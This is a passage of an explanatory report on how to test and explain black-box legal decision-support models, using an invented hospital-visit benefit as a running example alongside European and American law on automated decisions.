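# Explaining black-box legal decision-support systems: testing their reasons and inspecting their internals

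## Right decisions for wrong reasons: the problem and a running example

A legal decision-support system is software that proposes, predicts or scores the outcome of a legal case for a human who decides. Welfare agencies have used such software for decades, and courts have recently begun to use it to draft rulings. Some systems follow rules a programmer took from the statute. Others learn from past cases, and not even their makers can read how they get from the facts of a case to an answer. A system that learned from past cases can reach the right answer for legally unacceptable reasons. For example, it may rely on the length of the file or the country a complaint names.

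Anyone who must explain such a system, or judge someone else's explanation of it, can test its reasons from outside by choosing cases and recording the answers, which requires only the running system. They can also study the model's internal workings, but this requires the model itself and specialists who can analyze it.

### What the systems do

The Sociale Verzekeringsbank, which pays the Dutch state pension, uses an algorithm to determine whether someone is entitled to the pension and how much they will receive. The Algorithm Register's *Assessment of state pension provision*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, gives 1990 as the algorithm's starting year and describes it as following fixed rules. The Dutch court of audit, Algemene Rekenkamer (2022), lists the algorithm as support for the assessment of applications. Supporting an assessment is different from determining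 its result, but the difference may be small in practice because an official has little reason to depart from a program that is nearly always right.

The same agency also runs two risk-selection algorithms, according to a 2024–2025 document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Risk selection means that software scores or flags files so that officials know which to examine. A risk score affects whom the agency investigates but does not decide anyone's entitlement, and often no statute specifies what the score should be.

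Courts have started to use language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for drafting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026), half a dozen civil judges in the county began testing Learned Hand in February 2026. The tool summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings, partly from samples of the judge's own writing. The judges must review and edit each draft before they adopt it. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, objected that a tentative view greatly influences a judge who has not yet formed one, even when it comes from a human clerk. If he is right, a judge's review only partly protects against a badly reasoned draft.

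Many American federal judges already use these tools. Wu, in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*, reports a survey of 112 federal judges in which more than 60% had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work and about 22% used one daily or weekly. These figures cover every kind of use, and much of it is research or building a timeline. In England, Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued a position statement that AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) adds that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output. The judge has only the output to work from, and it does not show the process that produced it.

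### Readable rules and black boxes

A program of written rules can be wrong too, but people can find the error by reading the rules. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for statutes and describes how its developers used it to code the whole French family-benefit computation, which rests on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and some executive orders. They then closely read an existing open-source calculator, whose family-benefit file is 365 lines long, and found that the two programs differed on an income cap. Under article L755-12, that cap does not apply to single-child families in overseas territories. A lawyer and a programmer can settle that kind of disagreement by comparing the article with the code.

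A neural network has no such lines to read. It takes the facts of a case as numbers (age 62; spouse, 1 for yes) and passes them through layers of units called nodes. Each node multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and maps the sum to a fixed range. In one common version, a node's output is σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) always lies between 0 and 1. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. For a benefit claim, the last node's output is close to 1 for "entitled" and close to 0 for "not entitled".

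A program sets the network's weights by training it on labelled cases, meaning cases whose correct outcome is known. The program compares each of the network's outputs with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this until the outputs are close enough to the labels. The method is attractive because it uses decided cases and doesn't require anyone to understand the law that produced them.

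It also leaves behind something very hard to interpret. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, trained several small networks on claims for an invented welfare benefit. The simplest had 64 inputs, 12 hidden nodes and one output, which makes 780 weights, few enough to print on a few sheets of paper. Yet Bench-Capon could not tell from the raw weights that the applicant's sex, which the benefit rule uses, mattered more than some of the meaningless attributes he had added as noise. A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose path from one to the other they cannot read. A model can be a black box because its weights are secret or because people cannot interpret them, and publishing the weights solves only the first problem.

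### How a correct answer can rest on the wrong thing

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints by individuals against states. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found a violation. The predictions relied substantially on features of the text that have no legal bearing, or on information about nationality that the law forbids as a ground for a decision.

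One of these features came from how the dataset was built. About 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases were complaints that the court had turned away for formal reasons, such as a missed deadline, and the dataset labelled them "no violation". Almost all of them opened with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In the other cases the court puts that information in a separate section, which the dataset left out, so the word "represented" strongly predicted "no violation". The length of the facts and the identity of the accused state also differed between the two outcomes. As Santosh and colleagues point out, no judge rejects a complaint because the facts are short. But a model that relies on such signals will score well on any test drawn from the same files, because the test cases contain them too.

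A model can base its prediction on a trivial detail, such as punctuation that might depend only on a clerk's typing habits. *Knowledge is Power* (2022) reports that Legal-BERT, a language model for legal text, had associated an opening square bracket with five articles of the human-rights convention and the word "the" with article 5. In one case, removing a bracket from the description of the facts changed the prediction from no violation to a violation of all five articles.

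Newer language models write out reasons along with their answers, but a correct answer can still come with faulty reasons. For *Archimedes-AUEB at SemEval-2024 Task 5* (2024), a law professor and a law student read a language model's explanations for 16 correct answers to civil procedure questions. Eight explanations matched the expert analysis and eight did not, though the sample is tiny and the model is now old. More recently, in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of freedom-of-expression cases from the same court and asked for an assessment and a prediction. When the prompt set out the proper steps of reasoning, law students rated the assessments as more thorough (4.45 on a five-point scale, against 3.95 without the steps). Accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, a difference of one case in 22, and a program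 that always answered "violation" would also score 77%. Twenty-two cases are too few to show that better reasoning hurts prediction, but the result does show that accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning.

### Rationale, rationale check, inspection

A network has no intentions to report, so its "reasons" need a definition. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) defines a rationale as the knowledge structure that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. A model's rationale is whatever it has learned in place of that rule. The rationale is sound if it gives each legally relevant condition its proper effect and gives irrelevant facts none. A model with an unsound rationale can still be highly accurate if the test contains few cases where its rationale and the law lead to different decisions.

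In a rationale check, we infer a model's rationale using only its outputs on chosen cases, for example by submitting a hundred applicants who differ only in age and noting where the answer changes. In inspection, we study the model's weights and internal activity, including through experiments that change them. Older papers draw this line differently. Bench-Capon speaks of an "internal examination" of his networks, but he made the graphs he relies on by feeding the networks chosen applicants and plotting the outputs, which is a rationale check by our definition.

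### The hospital-visit benefit

Bench-Capon's invented benefit pays pensioners towards the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. It makes a good running example because the whole law fits in a small table.

| Condition | What the rule demands | How the facts work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Age | At least 60 for a woman, 65 for a man | A threshold that depends on sex |
| 2. Contributions | Paid in at least four of the last five contribution years | Any four of five will do |
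| 3. Marriage | The applicant is the patient's spouse | Yes or no |
| 4. Presence | The applicant is not absent from the UK | Yes or no |
| 5. Capital | No more than £3,000 | A single threshold |
| 6. Distance | Under 50 miles from the hospital for an in-patient, 50 or more for an out-patient | The effect reverses with the type of patient |

An applicant must meet all six conditions. Steging and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, write this as Eligible ⇔ C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ C₄ ∧ C₅ ∧ C₆. An applicant with exactly £3,000 meets the fifth condition as Bench-Capon worded it, but not under Steging and colleagues' formula. The six conditions use twelve facts about the applicant and the patient. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant attributes to see whether noise would spoil the learning, for a total of 64 inputs.

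Two of the conditions are harder than they look. Women meet the age condition at 60 and men at 65, so sex matters only between those ages. A model that ignored sex and required everyone to be 65 would be wrong only about women aged 60 to 64. If every age from 0 to 100 were equally common among men and women, those women would account for 5 of the 202 combinations of age and sex, or about 2.5%. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss an error of that size, even though the model would apply the wrong age threshold to every woman in that group.

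Whether a given distance satisfies the condition depends on the type of patient. Living 30 miles away satisfies it if the patient is staying in the hospital and defeats it if the patient is an out-patient. With patients split evenly between the two types and distances spread evenly from 0 to 100 miles, someone who knew only the distance, or only the patient's type, could predict whether the condition was met no better than chance. A method that looks at one fact at a time will therefore miss the information that the two facts provide together.

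Bench-Capon deliberately chose an artificial problem, because in a real area of law that nobody fully understands there would be no known rationale to compare with a network's. But the benefit lacks much of what makes law difficult, such as exceptions, precedents and terms like "reasonable" that require judgment. Bench-Capon also tested versions with blurred thresholds and got broadly the same results, and Steging and colleagues added a real set of rules from Dutch tort law that includes exceptions. The example is still best treated as an easy case. A method that fails on six known conditions is unlikely to do better on a body of case law, but success on them is weaker evidence of how a method would do there. Even in this easy case, Bench-Capon's networks ignored two of the six conditions while deciding about 99% of test cases correctly.

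### Three things people call an explanation

Suppose a 62-year-old man applies and meets the other five conditions, but the agency refuses him on the advice of the model that requires everyone to be at least 65. He asks for an explanation. He could be asking at least three questions, each with a different answer.

He may want a legal justification of the decision, which is easy to give. The rule sets the age at 65 for men and he is 62, so the refusal is correct. Bench-Capon contrasts law with fields such as speech recognition, where a correct answer is enough, and concludes that in law "the performance must also be justified". But a lawyer could write this justification without seeing the model.

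A causal account of how the model reached its output would differ from the justification. The model applied one age limit to both sexes, while the justification cites a rule for men that the model does not contain. The difference does not affect this applicant's outcome, but the same model will wrongly turn down a woman of 62.

The applicant may also want information that lets him contest the refusal. He needs to know which fact the agency held against him and where it got that fact, because the date of birth on file may be wrong. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) draws on records of similar disputes over CalFresh, California's branch of the main American food-assistance programme. Each record is a hearing decision that contains the agency's justification, the claimant's grounds for challenge and the outcome. One precise sentence about income or residency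 would help such a claimant far more than a description of a network's hidden layers.

These three are especially easy to confuse in language models, because a single piece of text can look like all of them. Raina and colleagues distinguish them. They graded only the assessment that GPT-5.4 presented with its answer, and compared the hidden reasoning before it to a student's notes during an exam or a court's private deliberations. This is a fair way to grade a justification, and they do not present it as a causal account. OpenAI does not release the model's raw reasoning, and the summary it may return instead was empty in half of the cases under the plainest prompt.

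### The question

Suppose someone tests a benefit model properly, varying age separately for men and women and distance for both types of patient, and the model gives the right answer every time. Is there still a reason to inspect its internals?

Testing a system's reasons is arguably enough, without inspecting its internals. The law specifies how each condition should affect the outcome, and a rationale check measures exactly that effect. If the age limit moves by five years when the applicant's sex changes, a benefits tribunal may have no reason to care which weights cause the change. But a check covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and choosing them requires knowledge of the rule. Bench-Capon could tell that his networks had missed two conditions because he had written the conditions himself. Whether testing is enough may also depend on who needs the explanation. An agency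 deciding whether to use a model is responsible for every future case, including kinds no tester imagined, whereas a claimant with a wrong date of birth on file has only one decision to overturn.

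## What the law requires an explanation to show

The hospital-visit model that requires everyone to be 65 correctly refuses a 62-year-old man but wrongly refuses a 62-year-old woman. The explanation the agency must give either of them depends on the law they invoke. European law mostly requires reasons for the decision, or an account of how the system used the person's data, and an agency can often supply both without inspecting the model's internals. The person affected has no automatic right to inspect them either. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators can demand a system's source code, but only after testing has not settled their questions. In the two best-known American cases, judges applied the constitutional guarantee of due process and asked whether people had a fair chance to dispute a secret score.

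### The judge's duty to give reasons

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) describes two obligations that follow from it. Judges must give reasons for their verdicts, both for the parties and for any higher court that hears an appeal. They must also disclose the relevant documents the court holds so that each side can respond.

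The duty to give reasons long predates the software, and a judge who adopts a draft from a language model or a clerk meets it if the judgment sets out the facts and the law and shows how they lead to the result. Evidence about the model, whether from tests or from its weights, is not a reason to decide a case either way. The duty to disclose documents might go further and cover a draft or risk score on the judge's screen, since either is arguably a document in the court's possession. But as Metikoš and Van Domselaar point out, no case law yet clarifies what Article 6 means for such systems.

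Some philosophers think the law should require only reasons that litigants can dispute. Zerilli and colleagues, whose 2019 argument Metikoš and Van Domselaar discuss, object to holding automated systems to a higher standard than human judges. Upbringing or mood may shape a judge's decision, but nobody requires the judge to have a brain scan. Litigants dispute the reasons in the judgment, and on this view those reasons are enough for a proper argument.

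The comparison works well for a judge who thought the case through and used the software as a prompt. It works less well for a judge who adopted the software's draft, because the published reasons then come from the process whose reliability is in doubt. A flaw in a widely used tool also affects every court that bought it, while one judge's quirks affect that judge's cases. Such a flaw is hard to find by reading judgments one at a time, because a correct result can be justified whatever produced it.

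### The right to an explanation in data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, covers how automated decisions are made as well as their results. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. When such a decision is made, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

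A benefits agency will usually rely on an authorising law, which must contain its own safeguards. Under the other two exceptions, the organisation responsible for the data (the controller) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), interpreted the phrase "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile telephone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. That company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score showing very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

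An Austrian court held in 2019 that the company owed CK more information. When the city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, CK went to the city's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check all this.

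The CJEU instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the controller cannot plead that the system is too complicated. The Court added that, for profiling like CK's, the national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

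This requirement suits someone who has to explain a neural network. Printing the 780 weights of Bench-Capon's simplest network would be the kind of disclosure the Court found inadequate, but anyone who can run the system can find out how its answer changes with the data. Suppose the agency tells the 62-year-old woman that the model would have approved her at 65. She can compare this with the statute, which sets the age at 60 for women, and she has her ground of appeal. The 62-year-old man would get the same explanation, and it would be correct, because the age for men is 65.

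The word "actually" still limits which explanations are acceptable. Dun & Bradstreet had given a tidy account that did not match the profile behind the refusal, and the CJEU held that if the national court confirmed the mismatch, the company would have to explain it. An account that merely sounds right therefore fails, whether a company lawyer or a language model wrote it. Trial runs on the real system have an advantage because they record what that system did.

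A claimant could still object that a "procedure" means the steps inside the machine, which trial runs do not reveal. The Court's remark about different data suggests otherwise, but the Court was cautious. It left the matter to the national court and was discussing credit profiling. A judge could reasonably want more than trial runs for a system in which dozens of facts interact.

The CJEU also gave CK less power to check the explanation than the expert had proposed, and it did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. She can verify her own data under another part of Article 15. If a check requires other people's data, the company must give that data to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides what she may see.

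These requirements apply only if the decision is solely automated. Metikoš and Van Domselaar conclude that in the courts the GDPR right would apply only to "robot judges", while the tools that courts actually buy assist a human. That may be slightly too narrow. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes an earlier CJEU ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), under which a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. By analogy, Article 22 might still apply when an official nearly always follows a benefit model. Extending this reasoning to a judge who edits a draft ruling would be a much bigger step.

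### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet also argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK anything more. Austrian law supported this argument because it generally excluded access that would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides whether the person may see all or part of it. Under the GDPR's recitals, the outcome should not be a refusal to provide any information at all.

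So secrecy can limit what a claimant learns, but it should not stop a court from inspecting the system. However, a judge who receives a file of weights in confidence will understand it no better than the claimant would, and the Vienna court needed an expert even for a credit score. Tests from outside ease the conflict between secrecy and disclosure somewhat, because a company can run the court's chosen cases and report the answers without handing over its formula. But with enough answers, a competitor could reconstruct a simple formula.

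Courts and agencies can also deal with secrecy before they buy a system. Metikoš and Van Domselaar suggest writing safeguards into the contract, but warn that developers may charge more or refuse the contract. A judiciary that builds its own system avoids the problem but has to pay for the staff.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. Point 8(a) of the annex covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts (2024 wording, reproduced by SpringLex). The legislators' stated reason is the risk of "potential biases, errors and opacity" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 61*).

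This entry covers drafting tools. The European Commission's guidance page *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes systems that draft judgments among its examples. One of them generates draft decisions in small claims from structured case data and legal templates. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose little risk, but the Commission considers this one too close to the decision to be exempt.

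The hospital-visit model would come under point 5(a), which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. A program of fixed rules, such as the Dutch state-pension algorithm, may fall outside the Act, because recital 12 excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people.

**What the court and the official must understand.** Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, lists the Act's requirements for high-risk systems in a consultation submission. They include transparency to users and human oversight, along with duties on data, documentation, accuracy, robustness and security. The transparency duty, in Article 13, protects the deployer, the court or agency that uses the system. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its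 accuracy and known risks. Under Article 14, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, resist relying on it too much, and override it.

Neither article prescribes a method of explanation. A provider could meet much of Article 13 with test results, although it can report only the limitations that someone has found. For instance, it could tell the agency that the model wrongly refuses women aged 60 to 64. Officials would then know which files to check by hand, which would help them far more than a description of the model's hidden layers.

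The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the Act's own right to an explanation, as amended in July 2026. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person must also consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain to them, clearly and meaningfully, what role the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. EU or national law can make exceptions, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

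This right applies even when a human makes the decision, which makes it more useful in court than the GDPR's. But it requires rather little information about the model. The system's role depends on how the organisation used it, specifically at what stage the official saw the output and whether the official could and did depart from it. The main elements of the decision are, on a natural reading, the facts and rules that supported it. An agency could find all of this in its own files.

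BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, says that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. On that reading, the agency would also have to identify what in the system's output counted against the person. AlgoSoc has published the more sceptical view that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. That seems less true of courts than of lenders, since the GDPR right hardly applies to the tools courts use.

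Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. Its recitals cite delays to the technical standards and to the national bodies and procedures that compliance depends on. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

The postponement does not mention the part of the Act that contains Article 86, and *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so in principle a litigant can already invoke the article. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A court could hold that the right applies to no systems until December 2027, or that Annex III already identifies the high-risk systems clearly enough, so an agency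 would be unwise to count on the later date.

**What regulators may inspect.** The Act's rules for market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce it, come closest to this report's question. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, these authorities get full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, where relevant and as far as their tasks require. They get the source code only on a reasoned request. Access must also be necessary to assess whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and testing, auditing and checks of the provider's data and documentation must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

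Testing is therefore the ordinary evidence, and the code is a last resort. This gives limited support to the view that tests can replace inspection, because the rule rests on the assumption that tests will sometimes fall short. It provides no criterion for recognising when they have. The authority has grounds to ask for more if the tests return strange answers, but not if they return correct answers because nobody thought to include women aged 60 to 64.

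Source code may also be the wrong thing to request. A neural network's code describes how to train and run the model, while whatever the model learned about age is in the weights. Article 74(13) does not mention weights, but MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports draft rules that would let the Commission inspect general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, including their source code and weights. If the Commission adopts these rules, it could have a clearer right to examine the model underneath a court's drafting tool than a national authority has to examine a benefit model.

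For justice systems, the supervisor is the data-protection authority or a body that meets the same legal conditions. European Commission text bars these authorities from affecting judicial independence or interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity. An authority can presumably examine the software a court bought, but it cannot question a judge about her use of it in a particular case.

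### Secret scores in American courts

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed a sentence that drew on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS had rated Eric Loomis a high risk, but its developer kept secret how it weighed the factors in its scores. Loomis argued that he was denied due process because he could not check the accuracy of the information used to sentence him.

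The court disagreed. Loomis could read the COMPAS report and check the facts that went into it, many of which came from public records or his own answers. He had no right to see how the tool turned those facts into a score, as long as judges limited how they used the score. A judge may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The court also required the scores to come with written warnings, including that the method is secret and that studies had questioned how it treated minority defendants. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers.

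The standard in *Loomis* protects a defendant from incorrect inputs much better than from a model that applies the wrong rule to them. Under that standard, the 62-year-old woman could confirm that the agency had recorded her age and sex correctly without learning that the model ignored her sex.

A federal trial court in Texas was less tolerant of secrecy in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district used scores that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and it was prepared to end a teacher's employment over low scores. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its algorithm as a trade secret. The district did not verify the scores. The court allowed the teachers' due-process claim to go forward because they had no meaningful way to ensure their scores were correct. The judge reasoned that SAS could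 keep its trade secret, and that the proper remedy was to stop the district from basing such decisions on secret scores. The parties settled before trial.

The rulings differ in large part because more depended on the score in *Houston*. Loomis's judge needed other reasons for the sentence, but a Houston teacher could lose a job over a score that nobody outside the company could reproduce. Neither ruling sets a national standard, because *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts and *Houston* is a preliminary decision by a trial court.

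Outside tests would have helped Loomis more than the Houston teachers. Someone with access to COMPAS could have changed one answer at a time and seen whether the score changed. In Houston, correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, so a teacher would have needed the whole district's data to rerun her own score. The obvious remedy was independent recalculation, but that required information the company would not release.

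### Explanation as a means of contesting a decision

*Houston* depended on whether people could dispute a result, and European law also treats explanation as a means of doing so. The CJEU described the main purpose of the GDPR right to an explanation as enabling people to express their view and contest the decision. Metikoš and Van Domselaar start from this purpose and ask what contesting a decision is meant to achieve, because neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies this. The answer affects how truthful an explanation has to be.

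An explanation meant to help correct errors must be faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the output. Otherwise the litigant may spend the hearing attacking a factor that hardly mattered. A plausible explanation might be enough if the purpose is to treat litigants with respect and let them be heard, since it gives them something to argue about. Metikoš and Van Domselaar favour a theory based on respect, which holds that courts should treat people as social and moral equals. They still conclude that explanations must be faithful and must address the individual case, because a discriminatory profiling system could come with a friendly explanation that denies any bias. The litigant would then leave feeling respected but would still have been wronged.

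Existing tools don't reliably give reasons that are both specific to the case and faithful to how the system reached its answer. ADELE, a pilot system that can predict case outcomes for Italian and Bulgarian judges, gives its users only a general description of how it works. INACIA, a Brazilian system built on a language model, sorts cases by whether they are "grounded in law" and writes specific reasons for each answer. Those reasons are easier to dispute than a general description, but they may not be faithful.

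Metikoš and Van Domselaar suggest that courts may need models simple enough for people to read directly, even if they are somewhat less accurate, to ensure that explanations are faithful. The argument for faithfulness is convincing, but the argument for simple models is less so. Their case against explaining models from outside rests largely on methods that build a simplified imitation of the model, which can be wrong. The statement that the model approves the same file when the age is 65 does not rely on an imitation. It is true of the real model and, though narrow, is enough for the woman of 62 to win her appeal.

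A stronger objection is that most litigants would never get that far. Edwards and Veale, whom Metikoš and Van Domselaar cite, call it a "transparency fallacy" to expect ordinary people and their lawyers to audit software. Many lack the time, money and skill, and benefit claimants have less time and money than most. If no woman between 60 and 64 appeals, the hospital-visit model will keep refusing all of them. An individual right to contest decisions works only if someone also examines the system across many cases.

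### Duties and the evidence that would meet them

| Duty | Who is entitled to it | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned judgment (European Convention, Article 6) | The parties | The judge's own reasons on facts and law; no evidence about the model |
| Explanation of a solely automated decision (GDPR, Article 15(1)(h)) | The person affected | A short, true account of the data used and how the system applied them; the effect of different data may suffice, and outside tests can show it |
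| Disclosure despite a claimed trade secret (GDPR) | The supervisory authority or court, which decides what the person sees | The information the company wants to protect |
| Transparency to the deployer (AI Act, Article 13, from December 2027) | The court or agency using the system | Instructions for interpreting the output, with accuracy and known risks; largely test results |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14, from December 2027) | The judge or official using the output | Known limitations, help with interpretation, and a working means to override the system |
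| Explanation of an AI-assisted decision (AI Act, Article 86, start date open to dispute) | The person affected | Records of how the official used the output, and the main facts and rules behind the decision |
| Access for enforcement (AI Act, Article 74) | The market surveillance authority | Documentation, data sets and tests; source code if these prove insufficient |
| Due process in sentencing (*Loomis*, Wisconsin) | The defendant | The report and its inputs, written warnings, and independent reasons for the sentence |
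| Due process in public employment (*Houston*, preliminary ruling) | The employee | A meaningful way to verify the score, such as independent recalculation |

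## Writing down the expected reasoning and testing for it

A rationale check compares a model's answers with the answers the law requires, so someone first has to write down what the law requires. This is easy for a benefit with six conditions, harder for a statute that refers to "common opinion", and harder still for the right to a fair trial. Steging and colleagues have tried all three, using artificial cases and small neural networks. The networks decided ordinary cases almost perfectly, but in each area of law the tests found conditions that the networks had learned less well than their overall score suggested, or had not learned at all.

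### The four steps

Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2023), in *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*, set out the method as follows:

1. Measure the model's performance on ordinary test cases, and continue if it is high enough.
2. Use expert knowledge of the law to build test sets that each target one part of the expected rationale.
3. Run the model on these sets and compare its answers with the correct ones.
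4. If the rationale needs improving, retrain the model on data tailored to the faults, then test again.

The second step takes most of the effort. To test the age condition of the hospital-visit benefit, the tester generates claimants who are all married to the patient, have all paid their contributions, and all meet the capital, presence and distance conditions, so only their age and sex affect the outcome. A model can score well on this dedicated test set only if it has learned how age and sex affect eligibility. Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time against known correct results.

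A bad score is a little harder to interpret than a good one, because the model might be wrongly refusing claimants for having too much capital. Plotting its decisions against age, separately for men and women, helps to find the cause.

The method works on any type of model because the tester only submits cases and reads the answers. But it requires someone who knows the law, and that person must make many choices. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not specify how to construct the test sets.

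The first step assumes that nobody will examine a model's reasons if it gets too many cases wrong. In their 2023 experiments, Steging and colleagues continued with such models anyway and found that retraining improved them too. An agency can reasonably skip the accuracy threshold, since a weak model's errors are also worth explaining.

### How a network can score 99% with two conditions missing

Bench-Capon trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on 2,400 artificial claims for the hospital-visit benefit. Half of the claimants met all six conditions. In the ineligible half, he made equal numbers fail each condition and set their other facts at random. The networks correctly decided 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%, respectively, of 2,000 new cases generated in the same way.

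He then built separate tests for age and distance. In the age test, he varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, for both sexes, with every other condition met. The networks with one and two hidden layers approved claimants of practically any age, including ten-year-olds, although the benefit was for pensioners. The three-layer network's decisions did depend on age and sex, but it approved people who were far too young and applied a 15-year difference between the sexes instead of five. All three networks ignored distance and the type of patient. The three-layer network came closest to the correct age condition but had the lowest accuracy, so anyone choosing between the networks by accuracy would have rejected it first.

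The networks could do so well because an ineligible claimant usually failed several conditions at once. Bench-Capon's calculation takes 2,400 cases, of which 1,200 are ineligible, with 200 built to fail each condition. It assumes that each of the other conditions also fails half the time by chance. Now suppose a network knows four conditions and simply assumes that the other two are met:

- It approves all 1,200 eligible claimants correctly.
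- It correctly refuses the 800 claimants who were built to fail one of the four conditions it knows.
- The other 400 were built to fail a condition it does not know. It still refuses them if they happen to fail one of the four it does know. The chance that they meet all four is (½)⁴, or 1 in 16, so it wrongly approves 400 ÷ 16 = 25 of them.

That is 25 errors in 2,400 cases, an accuracy of 98.96%, which Bench-Capon gives as 98.95%. In general, a network that has learned k of the six conditions makes (6 − k) × 200 × (½)ᵏ errors. Learning one condition gives 79% accuracy, learning two gives 92% and learning three gives 97%, so most of the accuracy comes from the first few conditions learned.

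The assumption of one half is cautious. In the data Steging and colleagues later generated, each of the five contributions is paid or unpaid at random, so only 6 of the 32 combinations contain at least four payments. Capital ranges from £0 to £10,000, so about 30% of random claimants fall under the limit. A random claimant therefore meets the contribution, marriage, presence and capital conditions with probability 6/32 × ½ × ½ × 0.3, or about 1 in 71. With those figures, a model that ignored age and distance would make about six errors in 2,400 and score 99.8%.

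When each ineligible claimant fails exactly one condition, a network's failure to learn a condition is no longer concealed. On such cases, Bench-Capon's networks scored 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. A network that had learned four conditions perfectly and ignored two would score 83.3%, because it would wrongly approve a third of the ineligible half. The real networks scored lower, so they must also have been unreliable on some of the other four conditions. If half the claimants in this test were eligible, as in the training data, the networks approved roughly half of the ineligible ones.

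### Retraining on tailored data

To fix this, Bench-Capon trained new networks on single-failure cases. A network that learns only four of the six conditions can no longer score well, because each condition is the only ground for refusal in a sixth of the ineligible cases. The three-layer network never scored much above 80% on these cases. The other two scored 97.91% and 98.08%, and their answers to the dedicated tests now resembled the rule. They correctly gave women the benefit five years earlier than men, but at 45 and 50 instead of 60 and 65. The effect of distance reversed at about 40 miles instead of 50.

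The one-layer network scored 99.25% on the ordinary test both before and after the retraining, even though it had gone from ignoring age to applying an age limit 15 years too low.

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, averaging each result over 50 runs. They also tried much larger training sets, in case 2,400 cases had simply been too few. These are the accuracies for networks with one hidden layer:

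| Training data | Ordinary cases | Single-failure cases | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
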